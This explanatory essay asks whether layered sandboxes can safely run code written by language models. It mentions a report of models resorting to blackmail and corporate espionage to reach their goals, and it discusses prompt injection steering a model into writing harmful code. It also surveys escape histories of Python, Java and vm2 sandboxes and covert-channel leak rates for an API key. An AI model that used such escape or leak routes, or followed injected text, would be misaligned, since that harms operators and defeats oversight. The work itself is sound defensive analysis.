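# Whether layered sandboxing without a formal proof can safely run arbitrary generated code

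## What does it mean to confine a program?

A sandbox is a mechanism meant to restrict what a running program can read, change or contact, so that a faulty or hostile program can do little harm to the computer it runs on. Web browsers use sandboxes to run scripts from unknown websites. In the last few years, the practice has spread to generated code, meaning programs that a language model writes and a machine runs before any person has reviewed them. A sandbox for generated code usually combines several imperfect layers of protection, and in most cases nobody has proved that together they confine every possible program. Whether it is safe to rely on them depends a good deal on what "confine" means, which computer scientists were already arguing about in the early 1970s.

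Developers who train coding models run the generated functions against tests in bulk and compute rewards from the results. Both *Code-A1* (2026) and *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describe sandboxes built for this. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) have a model write short Python functions that compute properties of DNA and RNA sequences, then run them over a biologist's data. Coding agents also read repositories, call tools and execute shell commands with little human oversight. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed research on the safety of the layer that executes those commands and found that the papers fall into groups that rarely cite one another.

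### A server, a key and a Python function

Take a server that holds an API key, a secret string with which it calls a paid outside service. The server sends a programming task to a language model, receives a Python function in reply and runs the function against a set of tests. It has these protections:

- a syntax check, which parses the function's text and rejects forbidden constructions;
- an import allowlist, which admits a few named libraries and no others;
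- a reduced set of built-in functions, without the ones that open files or run text as code;
- a separate process for the function, with a limit of, say, five seconds and 256 megabytes.

Suppose also that the separate process runs under the same user account as the server, and that the key is stored in a file this account can read. Many quick implementations are set up this way.

SeqMaestro is a real system close to this one. Its checker inspects the syntax tree, the structure Python produces when it parses code. It rejects imports that are not on a short list, attribute names that begin with a double underscore, and references to a few powerful built-ins, such as the one that opens files. It then compiles the same tree, so the code that runs is the code that passed. Saveliev and colleagues say that these measures make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but that stopping a patient adversary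 would require isolating the process, which they did not attempt.

The separate process in the example provides little of that isolation. A process with time and memory limits can still open every file and network connection that its user account may open. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test harness, which gives each generated program a timeout and a working directory but has no network isolation and no list of permitted files. A Python program run there has the privileges of its environment, and the paper recommends a container or virtual machine, with the network off by default, as the actual security boundary.

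The **host** is everything outside the sandbox that needs protecting: the server, its files, the key, the other programs on the machine and the account with the outside service. The **policy** defines what the sandboxed program may read, change, contact and consume. In the example, the function may read the arguments that the tests pass to it, change its own variables, return a value, and use up to five seconds and 256 megabytes. It may not contact anything. An **escape** occurs when the function exceeds the policy, for instance by reading the key. Returning a wrong answer is not an escape. Nor is sending confidential records to an address that a careless policy lets the function contact, although this still harms the owner of the records.

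The **kernel** is the privileged core of the operating system, which controls the disks, the network and the boundaries between programs. A program's request to the kernel is a **system call**. Adding two numbers needs none, while opening a file or starting another program needs at least one. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest* permits 78 kinds of system call to C and C++ programs and 312 to Python programs, because the Python interpreter needs more. In the running example, the syntax check, the allowlist and the reduced built-ins act on the function's text and the names within its reach, and nothing checks its system calls. If the function gets past these defenses, the kernel treats its requests exactly as it treats the server's.

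The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the policy. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines it slightly more narrowly, as the totality of protection mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. A numerical library on the allowlist would not usually count as a protection mechanism, but an error in its compiled code could undo every check written in Python. Under the broader definition, the trusted computing base of the example therefore contains the checker, the interpreter, the allowed libraries, the kernel, the processor and the part of the server that reads the result back. "Trusted" here means that the policy relies on these components, whether or not they deserve it.

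**Defence in depth** means using several protections so that one can fail without the whole system failing. NIST's *defense-in-depth* entry also counts people and operations as barriers, so a human reviewer can be a layer. A recent software example is the "Commit Boundary" pattern in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which parses and analyses generated code, runs it in a container, and validates the output before returning it. This takes 0.3 to 0.8 seconds from a cold start. However, layers only add depth where at least two of them protect the same thing. In the running example, the syntax check can't stop a legal loop that never ends, and if it misses something that threatens the key, the time limit won't protect the key.

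### What a policy protects

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, divides security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. Preventing these violations protects secrecy, integrity and availability, respectively. On the server, secrecy covers the key and any confidential records among the test inputs. Integrity covers the server's files and the record of which tests passed. Availability means that the server keeps answering other requests while a function loops forever or fills the memory.

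Preventing a program from leaking data is separate from preventing it from altering data. A sandbox may stop a function from changing anything on the host and still let it send a secret key to a stranger. On a machine with no network connection and no secrets, a program can still delete a directory containing a week's work. Nobody can judge whether a sandbox is secure until its policy specifies which of these protections it must provide.

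A function can also do harm without violating the policy, by misusing the permissions it has been granted. If the task requires it to call the paid service and the policy allows this through the server, the function can run up a large bill with pointless calls. A version of this problem arises constantly for *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining coding agents on developers' machines, because agents need to reach model providers, package registries and documentation sites while the data on the machine must not reach an attacker. The return value is also a permission. If the server accepts any function that passes the tests, it will accept one that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, and a sandbox won't prevent this. A narrower policy can reduce this kind of harm, but better enforcement of the same policy can't, which is presumably why *Knowledge boundary probing and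 demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* assigns operational misuse to graded human oversight and leaves only the running of arbitrary code to the container.

### Who wrote the function

The server receives only the text of a program, which could come from any of three quite different authors. Protection that is more than enough against one may be nearly useless against another.

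Most of the time, the program's author is a model that makes mistakes, such as writing an endless loop or deleting the wrong directory. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic AI Security* that ambiguous instructions and long conversations make this worse even without an attacker. Simple measures work well against such mistakes. *Code-A1* wraps each generated function in a timeout so that one endless loop does not hold up a whole batch. *CodeV* (2025), which trains a model to answer questions about images by writing code, routes file operations into a controlled workspace, scans the code for operations that delete, move or rename files, and stops any run that exceeds a time limit. It claims that the sandbox "guarantees safe, consistent, and debuggable execution". That may be nearly true when the author only makes mistakes, but a scan and a timer fall far short of guaranteeing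 it for all authors, and SeqMaestro's verdict on a stricter checker is a better guide. Saltzer and Schroeder found the same confusion in the batch-processing systems of their day, which had many features for preventing mistakes. They wrote that such features can make it likely that any breach is deliberate, but that it would still be wrong to claim that they provide security.

A model may also write harmful code because hostile text in its input steered it, which is usually called prompt injection. In the indirect form, the instructions sit in a web page, file or tool result that the model processes for an innocent user. Chhabra and colleagues cite adaptive attacks of this kind that succeeded half the time against eight defences designed to stop them. On the example server, the hostile text could be a comment in a task description that someone copied from a public repository. SeqMaestro is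 also exposed because its prompts contain rows of the user's data, so without the checks a malicious input file could cause code of the attacker's choosing to run. The attacker's skill matters more here than the model's, since the hostile text can contain a finished program for the model to copy.

The author of a program may also be a capable person or model that is trying to escape. People have always done this. For models, Chhabra and colleagues mention that Anthropic researchers observed models with enough autonomy resorting to blackmail or corporate espionage to fulfil their goals. This makes it unwise to assume that a model will never work against its operators, although blackmail is not the same as escaping a Python process. An error-prone model writes a few bad programs by chance, whereas an adversary looks for one that the sandbox fails to hold, submits it, and can study every rejection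 along the way.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who must give confidential data to a service, which is a program that somebody else owns. Lampson assumed that designers already knew well enough how to keep the service from accessing data without permission. Two dangers remained. The service might not do what its owner advertised, and Lampson saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program. The service might also leak the customer's data to its owner, and preventing this leak is the confinement problem.

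In the example, the customer is the server, the service is the generated function, and the owner is whoever planted the hostile text or otherwise stands to gain. The data could be confidential records the server passes to the function as test inputs.

Lampson aimed to confine an arbitrary program, meaning that any program, once confined, would be unable to leak data. A program that works unconfined need not work under confinement, and a misbehaving program may well be stopped when it tries to escape. He also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes when a program runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. A sandbox that confines programs therefore doesn't need to tell good ones from bad ones.

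**Confinement** here means the guarantee that no program, however written, can violate the policy while it runs in the sandbox. This extends Lampson's idea from secrecy to the whole policy. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary uses the narrower sense, in which a borrowed program can access data but cannot release it.

To illustrate the problem, Lampson listed seven leaks and sorted them into three types of channel. Storage channels use anything the supervisor (his word for what is now the kernel) maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill. Covert channels are those not intended to carry information.

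| No. | Lampson's leak | Class | A counterpart on the example server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service remembers the data until its owner calls it | Storage | Variables left over in a process that the server reuses for the next function |
| 1 | It writes a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | A file in a shared directory |
| 2 | It writes a temporary file, which the owner reads before it disappears | Storage | A scratch file that other accounts can open |
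| 3 | It sends a message to a process of its owner's | Storage | A connection to another program on the machine |
| 4 | It encodes data in the bill | Legitimate | Running times and pass marks in the test report |
| 5 | It opens and closes files, and another program observes which are in use | Storage | A lock on a shared cache file |
| 6 | It varies its load on the system, and another program observes the slowdown | Covert | Load on a machine that several customers share |

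The later leaks on the list are more serious. Leak 5 requires only that the service have permission to read a file. Some systems don't let one program write a file while another is reading it, so one program can set a bit by keeping the file in use or leaving it free, and another can test it. With three such files, two programs can stay in step and pass a stream of bits. Leak 6 requires no file permission. The service varies how much it computes or reads the disk, and a program running at the same time can detect the change. The signal is noisy, but codes from information theory can carry a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Side channels in modern processors are related to this leak.

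His rules first require a confined program to be memoryless, so that it can keep nothing from one call to the next. He thought this requirement, which prevents leak 0, was easy to enforce. A memoryless program is confined if it also obeys the rule of **total isolation**, which forbids it to call any other program. A call is any transfer of control that the program causes.

He immediately called the rule "quite impractical", and the leaks show why. Leak 5 uses ordinary requests to the supervisor, so total isolation has to forbid those, even the ones that look innocuous. A Python function, for example, could not ask for more memory. Leak 6 uses requests that the program never makes explicitly. The supervisor takes control whenever it moves memory to and from disk or shares the processor among several programs, and total isolation would have to forbid these transfers of control too.

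The next rule, **transitivity**, relaxes this by letting a confined program call an untrusted program, provided that the called program is confined too. The function may use an imported library as long as the library runs under the same restrictions. A trusted computing base is still unavoidable, because the supervisor itself cannot be confined. The customer has to trust the supervisor not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

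Lampson thought a trusted supervisor could manage the storage channels once someone had identified them all. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed **masking**, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. He compared a customer setting the bill this way to a purchase order, which the vendor is free to refuse. The server in the example could mask its running time by reporting five seconds for every function, however long it took. Under **enforcement**, the supervisor must then make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, by slowing it down, generating spurious disk traffic or doing whatever else is necessary.

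All this may be demanding, and Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels. How well that protects a secret depends on the secret's size. At one bit per second, a channel would need about 93 days to carry a megabyte of records, but only a little over four minutes, or 52 runs of five seconds each, to carry a 256-bit key. The test report can leak more per run. If the function can read the key and the function's author sees ten separate pass marks per run, 26 runs are enough.

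Lampson acknowledged a weakness in his argument. A trustworthy supervisor has to guard against every channel, so its designers must list them all and block each one. He thought the number of channels was "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that there would be any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained the full range of possibilities he could think of, and he treated it as complete for the sake of a plausibility argument. His rules therefore show how to confine a program given a complete list of channels, which nobody has.

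Twenty years later, the US government formally required its most trusted systems to be searched for covert channels. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes the analysis as assuring the discovery of "(hopefully all)" illicit ways to leak information. By then the official definition of a covert channel had widened to any channel that transfers information in violation of the security policy, which includes Lampson's storage channels as well as his covert ones. A list of channels therefore applies only to one policy and one design. A path between two programs is a covert channel if the policy forbids them to communicate, but it may be legitimate under a policy that allows it. The design matters too. In Gligor's example of a shared memory allocator, letting programs claim and release segments dynamically creates a channel between them,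 and fixing the allocation in advance removes it. The list must therefore be checked again whenever the system is redesigned. Noninterference, a later definition, avoids the need for a list by requiring that changes to secret data change nothing an unauthorised observer can see.

Ordinary software has many plainer faults than leaks this subtle. In an interview with MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a computer security researcher with decades of experience offered as the "optimistic view" that covert channels are the least of our worries in a typically complex modern system. That is surely right for the example server, where a function that can open the key file doesn't need to modulate the processor load to leak the key. But covert channels are still a danger, and a policy that promises secrecy against every program must also cover leak 6.

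### The programs tried and all programs

Confinement means that for every program *p* and every input *x*, running *p* on *x* in the sandbox stays within the policy. Suppose the example server has run a million generated functions, a security team has attacked it for a month, and no one has found an escape. This evidence covers only the programs that somebody tried. There are more than 10^1977 texts of a thousand printable characters, and although most of them are not valid Python, too many are valid to test each one.

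The million clean runs are still some evidence of safety against an error-prone model. If the monitoring would have caught any violation, and if the next function comes from the same model doing the same kind of task, then the rate of violations is below about three in a million with 95 per cent confidence. The first condition is doubtful because, although damage to files tends to show, Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves the customer with no sign that it happened. "No escape has been found" may therefore mean only that nobody could have found one. The second condition fails against an adversary, whose code does not come from the same distribution. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that normal users do not attempt improper access, so the flaws that permit it go unnoticed in ordinary use. Penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems, which looked for such flaws deliberately,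 succeeded every time.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because one has to show that every possible threat has been anticipated. Since a single escape refutes the claim that a sandbox confines programs, testing cannot establish that claim, however many programs stay inside, without an argument about the sandbox itself that covers programs nobody has written yet.

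## How do checks inside a language runtime work, and how do they fail?

An **in-process sandbox** restricts untrusted code from inside the language runtime, the software that executes the program, and runs in the same process as that code. The example server's syntax check, import allowlist and reduced built-ins all work this way. They add almost no overhead, and they let the host pass live objects to the untrusted code instead of converting everything to text and back. But the untrusted code shares an interpreter and its memory with the checks that restrict it.

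### What each check can detect

Before the function runs, the server has only its text. Parsing turns `table.sum()` into a tree that represents a call to an attribute named `sum` of something named `table`. A scan of the tree can reject forbidden names. But the tree doesn't show which object `table` will refer to when the program runs, or what text the program will compute. No algorithm can work this out exactly for every program. A scan can therefore either reject every access it cannot resolve, which rules out a lot of ordinary Python, or allow those accesses and miss some harmful ones.

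Some tools keep checking while the program runs. RestrictedPython, a library long used by the Zope web server, compiles code so that sensitive operations pass through guard functions that the host supplies. Plone, a content management system built on Zope, uses it for scripts that people add through the management interface, and Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython* describes a security check on every function call. The local executor in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for agents that act by writing Python, walks the syntax tree and carries out each step itself, so it can check real values and count operations. But when the program calls a library function, the ordinary interpreter runs it, and the executor has no control over what happens inside.

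An import allowlist is easier to enforce, since a module is either on the list or not, but deciding what to put on it is hard. Collective Ambidexterity's *About RestrictedPython*, written with Plone sites in mind, explains that nobody can vet the whole Python library for safety, so RestrictedPython marks a few modules such as `math` and `random` as safe and leaves the rest unavailable. A statistics task needs more than those modules, and once the server allows a large numerical library, the function can use everything in it, including any routines that read and write files, because the allowlist checks only the import.

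Python finds functions such as `open` in a table of built-in names, and the server can give the generated function a shorter table. A direct reference to `open` then fails, even if the scan missed it. But the function itself stays in the process, because the interpreter and the libraries need it, and the shorter table doesn't block other ways of reaching it. Even a tiny visible namespace also has a huge amount of code behind it, according to the Python core developer Victor Stinner, quoted in *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016). The text-string type alone brings in about 20,000 lines of C.

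Sometimes the function needs a dangerous object to do its task, such as a connection to the paid service. The server can give it a wrapper around the connection that receives each operation and forwards only the permitted ones. Because the wrapper works on real values at run time, it can enforce rules that no scan could, such as a maximum of ten calls, which would also cap the bill. But it must also cover everything those calls return. If a permitted call returns an object or error that refers to the unwrapped connection, the function can use that reference to bypass the wrapper.

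### Many routes to one object

The objects in a running program can be drawn as points, with an arrow from one to another wherever some operation on the first yields the second. The generated function starts with its arguments, the permitted built-ins and the permitted modules. Other objects in the program can open a file, start a program or reach the network. The sandbox works only if no chain of arrows leads from the function's starting objects to one of these dangerous objects. A filter on names deletes arrows, and it has to break every such chain.

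Python and JavaScript give a program many ways to reach one object from another, most of them deliberate. Debuggers, testing tools and error reports depend on introspection, which lets a program examine its own objects, their types and the calls in progress. A filter's developer therefore faces the same problem as Lampson's supervisor, which could block every channel if it had a complete list. The list also has to stay complete, and each release of the language can add new routes. The people who add them are trying to improve error handling or speed and have no particular reason to think about someone else's sandbox.

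An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden names (a denylist, or blacklist in older texts) because it blocks any construct that nobody has considered. But its author must still know everything that code can reach through each permitted object, which is a lot for a complex object such as a numerical array.

### Python's attempts

Python once shipped with two modules for this purpose, `rexec` for restricted execution and `Bastion` for restricted access to objects (Python Wiki, *Python Library Reference*). The developers disabled both in Python 2.3, released in 2003. They explained in the release notes that a new kind of class, added in Python 2.2, had opened new ways out of the restricted environment, and that nobody had the interest or time to close them.

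In 2010 Stinner made another attempt at a Python sandbox. A developer called Tav had written a small one and challenged Python's core developers to break it. They quickly did, but Stinner thought the idea was worth pursuing, added more protections and released the result as pysandbox that June. Nick Coghlan, replying in *The pysandbox project is broken*, recalled that pysandbox began as an attempt to prove the sceptics wrong. In *Python jails*, Stinner (2011) described the design as an allowlist for built-ins and a blocklist for object attributes. A year later, in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, Stinner (2012) conceded that with a blocklist "any omission would lead to a vulnerability".

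*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes several escapes from pysandbox, a sandbox for Python. The first came three months after release and involved the table of built-ins, which sandboxed code could alter. Stinner blocked some ordinary dictionary operations to protect the table, but someone found another way to change it just afterwards. More flaws followed seven months later. In the autumn of 2013, a security challenge produced two escapes in less than a day. One used a flaw in the built-in that compiles source text and exposed files on the disk, while the other used a flaw in the handling of error tracebacks and exposed names belonging to the trusted part of the program.

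Stinner fixed both and then withdrew the project as "broken by design". Introspection gave sandboxed code too many ways to escape. The whole Python core also had to be free of exploitable bugs, because a single one was enough to escape. Two of its directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C.

Stinner also complained that his protections had made pysandbox almost useless for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. A program could not delete an entry from a dictionary, and the host could not pass it an arbitrary object. A language model writes ordinary Python, so a filter this strict would reject many correct answers and, judging by pysandbox's record, still let a determined attacker escape. Stinner removed the time limit because it couldn't interrupt long computations in functions written in C. The example server's limit doesn't have this problem, since the operating system can stop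 a separate process from outside. In the archived pysandbox repository, he now advises people to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite".

### Java's Security Manager

Java's designers instead put the check at the sensitive operation itself. Just before opening a file, for example, the Java libraries called a component named the Security Manager. In principle, the check applied however the program had reached that operation.

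Runtime checks worked well enough while Java was small. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that began the Security Manager's retirement, Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so it was feasible to put a check before every operation. The rule was also simple. Code on the user's machine could do anything, while applets, the small programs that browsers downloaded from web pages, could not access files or the network. Then the libraries grew, and Java 1.2 replaced the rule with separate permissions for each body of code.

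Under the new scheme, each check inspected the call stack, the chain of functions waiting for one another to finish, and allowed the operation only if every caller had permission. Trusted library code sometimes had to stop this inspection early by asserting its own permission. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of a program that may not read files but uses the date and time library, which must read Java's time-zone database. By 2024, more than 1,000 methods had to check for permission, and more than 1,200 had to raise their privileges in this way. Every sensitive operation needed a check, and developers could forget one. Each privileged method also used its own permissions to carry out requests that might come from hostile code.

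Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), collected 87 public exploits, tested them, cut each down to its essential lines and merged the duplicates, which left 61. These relied heavily on nine recurring weaknesses, including the confused deputy, a trusted component that an untrusted caller induces to misuse its privileges. All the attacks fell into three categories: those that needed a single step, those that gained access to internal classes closed to applications, and those that broke the rules keeping a class's private data private. The number of internal packages closed to applications grew from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8. Patches often closed only the reported hole, so attackers could repair a blocked exploit by substituting a similar flaw.

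The sample can't show how often the sandbox failed in use, because it contains only published attacks, and 52 of the original 87 came from one research company. It is better evidence of why the sandbox failed, because the same few weaknesses kept leading to new exploits. If the failures had been unrelated mistakes, patching would have eliminated them.

OpenJDK retired the Security Manager mainly because hardly anyone used it and it took a great deal of work to maintain, rather than because of escapes. A developer who wanted to restrict only file reading still had to grant every other permission the program needed, and the checks were slow. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most of the few applications that turned it on granted all permissions to their code. OpenJDK deprecated it in 2021 and permanently disabled it in JDK 24, released in March 2025. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently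 Disabled* says a future release will remove what is left of its programming interface. The decision doesn't show that the design was impossible to secure. For sandboxing, the maintainers now recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system mechanisms.

### vm2 and Node.js

Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, has a built-in module called `vm` that executes code with its own set of global variables. The official documentation, *VM (executing JavaScript)*, warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and should not be used to run untrusted code, but many people have mistaken it for a sandbox. The version 25 documentation includes the same warning.

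The vm2 library was an attempt to turn this module into a real sandbox by surrounding untrusted code with proxies, objects that intercept every interaction with the host. Its maintainers discontinued it in 2023, after nine years. In the announcement, *Discontinued*, founder Patrik Simek wrote that Node's growing complexity had left them with "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and that recent reports showed more than one isolated problem. His co-maintainer attributed most of the new vulnerabilities to the way Node intercepts calls that native code should handle. When a user asked why nobody had found them earlier, the co-maintainer answered that nobody on the project had looked into those cases, and that they had limited time to study Node and its engine.

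Simek revived vm2 in late October 2025 without giving a reason, as heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports. The advisories resumed:

- Version 3.10.2 fixed a critical escape in the filtering of promise callbacks, which vm2 applied in one place and had omitted in a parallel one.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), published in May, records a full escape that let sandboxed code run commands on the host. It involved WebAssembly, a portable low-level code format, and affected only Node 25.
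- In another 2026 advisory, vm2's maintainers reported that their denylist of dangerous modules lacked three monitoring modules that operate on the whole process. Sandboxed code with permission to import them could observe the host application's data.

The first and third are omissions of the kind Stinner described. The second shows that a sandbox can become less secure just because the host upgrades its runtime.

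The long list of vm2 advisories partly reflects how many people look for flaws in it, because so many projects depend on it. Snyk put its downloads at about 1.5 million a week in 2026. But the maintainers also expect new bypasses, and their current documentation strongly recommends stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources. It describes vm2 as suitable when the code's source is relatively trusted, other layers of protection are in place and the operator accepts the risk. The May 2026 documentation adds that vm2 alone doesn't prevent every form of resource exhaustion, so the host also needs to limit the process's memory.

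### Filters still in use for Python

Unlike the other Python projects, RestrictedPython has lasted, and its maintainers support Python versions up to 3.14. They promise less than Stinner did. According to the documentation, it is a tool for defining a subset of the language, "not a sandbox system or a secured environment", and the host has to supply the policy.

Keeping the subset safe still takes constant work. RestrictedPython's *Changes* records that version 8.0, in January 2025, banned a newer form of error handling, allowed since version 6.0, because it might permit an escape. The cause was a bug in the standard Python interpreter that could make it treat one type of object as another. The maintainers, quoted in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), thought the bug should be fixed in Python itself and removed the construct in the meantime. Even a perfect list of forbidden names would not have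 helped, because they had deliberately permitted the construct.

A second case was an omission in RestrictedPython's own code. *CVE-2026-55830* (2026), a July notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a check on function argument names that covered three kinds of argument but missed a fourth. The omission let a program bypass the host's access policy until version 8.3 fixed it.

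Hugging Face also warns, in its 2025 documentation for smolagents, which people use specifically to run generated code, that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. It directs users who need robust isolation to containers or remote machines. Saveliev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SeqMaestro's checker.

### Handing out authority instead of forbidding names

Each of these systems started with a language in which any code can request any file, then tried to remove that power. Security researchers use the term **ambient authority** for power that a program has merely because of where it runs, without anyone granting it. For example, the generated function can access the key file because it runs under the server's user account.

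An object-capability language has no ambient authority. Code can use an object, including a file or network connection, only if it holds a reference to it, and code cannot forge references. A reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it is called a **capability**. New code starts with the references its caller passes in and can get others only from code that already holds them. In the picture of points and arrows, the only arrows leading out of the function's starting points are ones that somebody chose to provide, so nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden routes.

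Mettler, Wagner and Close, in *Joe-E*, built such a language by restricting Java. They removed native methods, which can do anything, and the reflection features that let a program read another object's private data. Their checker requires everything in the global scope to be immutable, because any code can reach a global object, and allows only a safe subset of the standard libraries. The result still looks like Java, but a reviewer can reason about one part of a program without reading the rest. In one of their examples, a log object only lets other code append a line. To confirm that no other code can erase an entry, a reviewer has to read only the short class that defines the log.

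In another example, close to the running one, a graphics program downloads an untrusted plug-in that converts the bytes of an image file into a bitmap. The plug-in must implement an interface that accepts bytes, returns bytes and requires the object to be immutable, which the checker verifies at compile time. The plug-in can't write files or send network packets, because it has no references to files or the network. Because it is immutable, it also can't carry information from one image to the next, which meets Lampson's requirement that a confined program be memoryless. The worst it can do to the data is decode an image wrongly.

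Google's Caja applied the same idea to web pages. It rewrote third-party scripts so that a page could include them and decide which objects each one received. *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* (Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, 2010) formally defines capability safety and shows that it implies authority safety, a more general property that limits how running one component can enlarge the authority of another. Authority safety in turn implies isolation, meaning that components that start with no authority in common can't interfere with each other. The paper also proves that a subset of JavaScript based on Caja is capability safe, and that a second, more expressive subset is authority safe even though it doesn't follow the capability model.

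These theorems cover every program in the two subsets, but not full JavaScript or faults in any particular browser or in Caja's own code. Google archived Caja in January 2021 because of known vulnerabilities and a lack of maintenance.

Hardened JavaScript continues the approach on ordinary JavaScript engines. It freezes the standard objects that all code shares, so that one program can't tamper with them to influence another. It then runs untrusted code in compartments, each with a global object containing only what the host puts there. One user in the thread about vm2's discontinuation reported moving to Endo, an implementation of Hardened JavaScript.

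The usual objection to capability languages is that existing software doesn't fit them. Mettler and colleagues accept this and say that Joe-E is for newly written code. Generated code is always newly written, and a model can be told which subset to use, so the objection is weaker here than it was in 2010. It still applies to libraries. Mettler and colleagues point out that any ordinary Java component in a mixed program keeps its full power and needs as much review as before, and a numerical library in C would be in the same position on the example server. Withholding references also doesn't stop a function from looping forever. The guarantees of capability languages depend on a correct interpreter. A bug like the one that forced RestrictedPython to ban a form of error handling could give code a reference that nobody passed to it, and then only barriers outside the process would limit the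 damage.

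## What do system-call filters, containers and virtual machines change?

Unlike checks in a language runtime, barriers outside the process are enforced by code outside the process's memory, in the kernel or a layer below it. The processor and the kernel give each process its own memory, and a process can't normally read or write anything beyond it. The generated function can move from one Python object to another, but every object it finds belongs to its own process. To reach anything else, it has to make a system call, which the kernel can refuse.

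A defender therefore has a much shorter list to check. Linux has a few hundred system calls, each numbered and documented, whereas nobody can list all the routes between Python objects. The defender can also ignore what happens inside the process. If the function exploits a flaw in the interpreter and takes it over completely, it can make any system call with any arguments, but the defender should design a kernel barrier for that case from the start.

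However, the kernel has to handle every permitted call correctly, and a mistake in handling one can give the function the kernel's privileges. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* puts the Linux kernel at over 40 million lines. Much of that is drivers for hardware that a given machine doesn't have, but the part a program can reach is still very large. The main mechanisms differ mostly in how much of the host's kernel the function can still reach. None of them prevents Lampson's leak 6, in which a program signals by varying the load on the machine.

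### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", lets a Linux process restrict which system calls it can make. The process loads a small program, called a filter, into the kernel, which then runs it on the number and arguments of every system call the process makes. Depending on the result, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, kills the process or refers the call to a supervising process. Filters use the bytecode of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), designed in 1992 to select network packets. Kerrisk (2023), in *System Programming for Linux Containers*, describes a filter as a declaration that we don't trust the code that runs after it. A process can't remove a filter it has installed, so the example server can start a process, install the filter and then run the generated function.

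A seccomp filter can check only the values of a system call's arguments. When a program opens a file, the argument is a pointer, which is the address in the program's memory where the file's name is stored. The filter can't follow pointers to read the name, so it can block opening files altogether, but it can't let the program open a numerical library while blocking the file that holds the API key. The restriction exists because another thread could otherwise change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the design makes such time-of-check-to-time-of-use attacks on filters impossible.

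On the example server, if the process imports every library before it installs the filter, the filter can forbid opening any more files, so the function can't open the key file. But if the function imports libraries as it runs, the filter has to permit opening files, and the key is exposed again. The documentation says that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents it as a way to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach. The server's security still depends on the kernel code behind each permitted call and on the person who chose which calls to permit.

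Choosing which system calls to allow is harder than it looks. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour to confine a 115-line C program that checks whether a port on a remote server is open and logs the result. Six produced a working filter. All six filters allowed named calls and blocked the rest, but no two were the same, although Alhindi and Hallett had expected similar solutions. The filters permitted between 9 and 27 system calls.

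Two of the six developers largely copied the calls that a tracing tool had recorded, including those a program makes only while starting up. Their filters permitted 15 calls that the program didn't need, including one for running another program. One of the two had ChatGPT write the filter. Its first version allowed everything by default, which he noticed and corrected. He took longer than anyone else who finished. Only one of the seven restricted the arguments of any call. Alhindi and Hallett asked about opening the program's files and connections first, so that a stricter filter could follow. One developer saw no need, another thought it too complicated and a third hadn't considered it.

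Seven people are too few to generalise from, as Alhindi and Hallett say. But the developers had an easier task than the server has, because they could read the program and watch it run. Nobody knows in advance what a generated function will do, so its filter has to suit the interpreter and every permitted library. Such a filter will usually be broad, as the Python filter in *Klear-CodeTest* is.

### Rules about files and ports

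Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, can distinguish between the library and the key. According to the kernel's guide, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a process first names the kinds of action to control, such as reading or writing files, and then lists exceptions. One exception might allow reading anything under the directory that holds Python's libraries. The kernel denies every other action of the named kinds. The restrictions also apply to any process that the restricted one starts, and a restricted process can add restrictions but never remove them.

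Users can apply Landlock without administrator rights, which makes it a direct remedy for the server's worst flaw. The generated function still runs under the server's account, but it loses much of the file access it would otherwise inherit from that account, including access to the key.

Landlock's network rules are coarser. They identify ports, not hosts, so permission to connect to port 443, which secure web traffic uses, covers every server that listens on that port. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page for version 7.0 lists rules for TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, and the documentation for version 7.2 adds UDP, which name lookups and many other services use.

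Since old kernels lack the newer rules, Salaün recommends a "best-effort" approach, in which a program checks which rules the kernel supports and drops the rest. That makes sense for limiting the damage from an application's own bugs. It is riskier for generated code, because the same sandbox may block a connection on one machine and allow it without warning on another. An operator who depends on a rule should refuse to run generated code on a kernel that doesn't support it.

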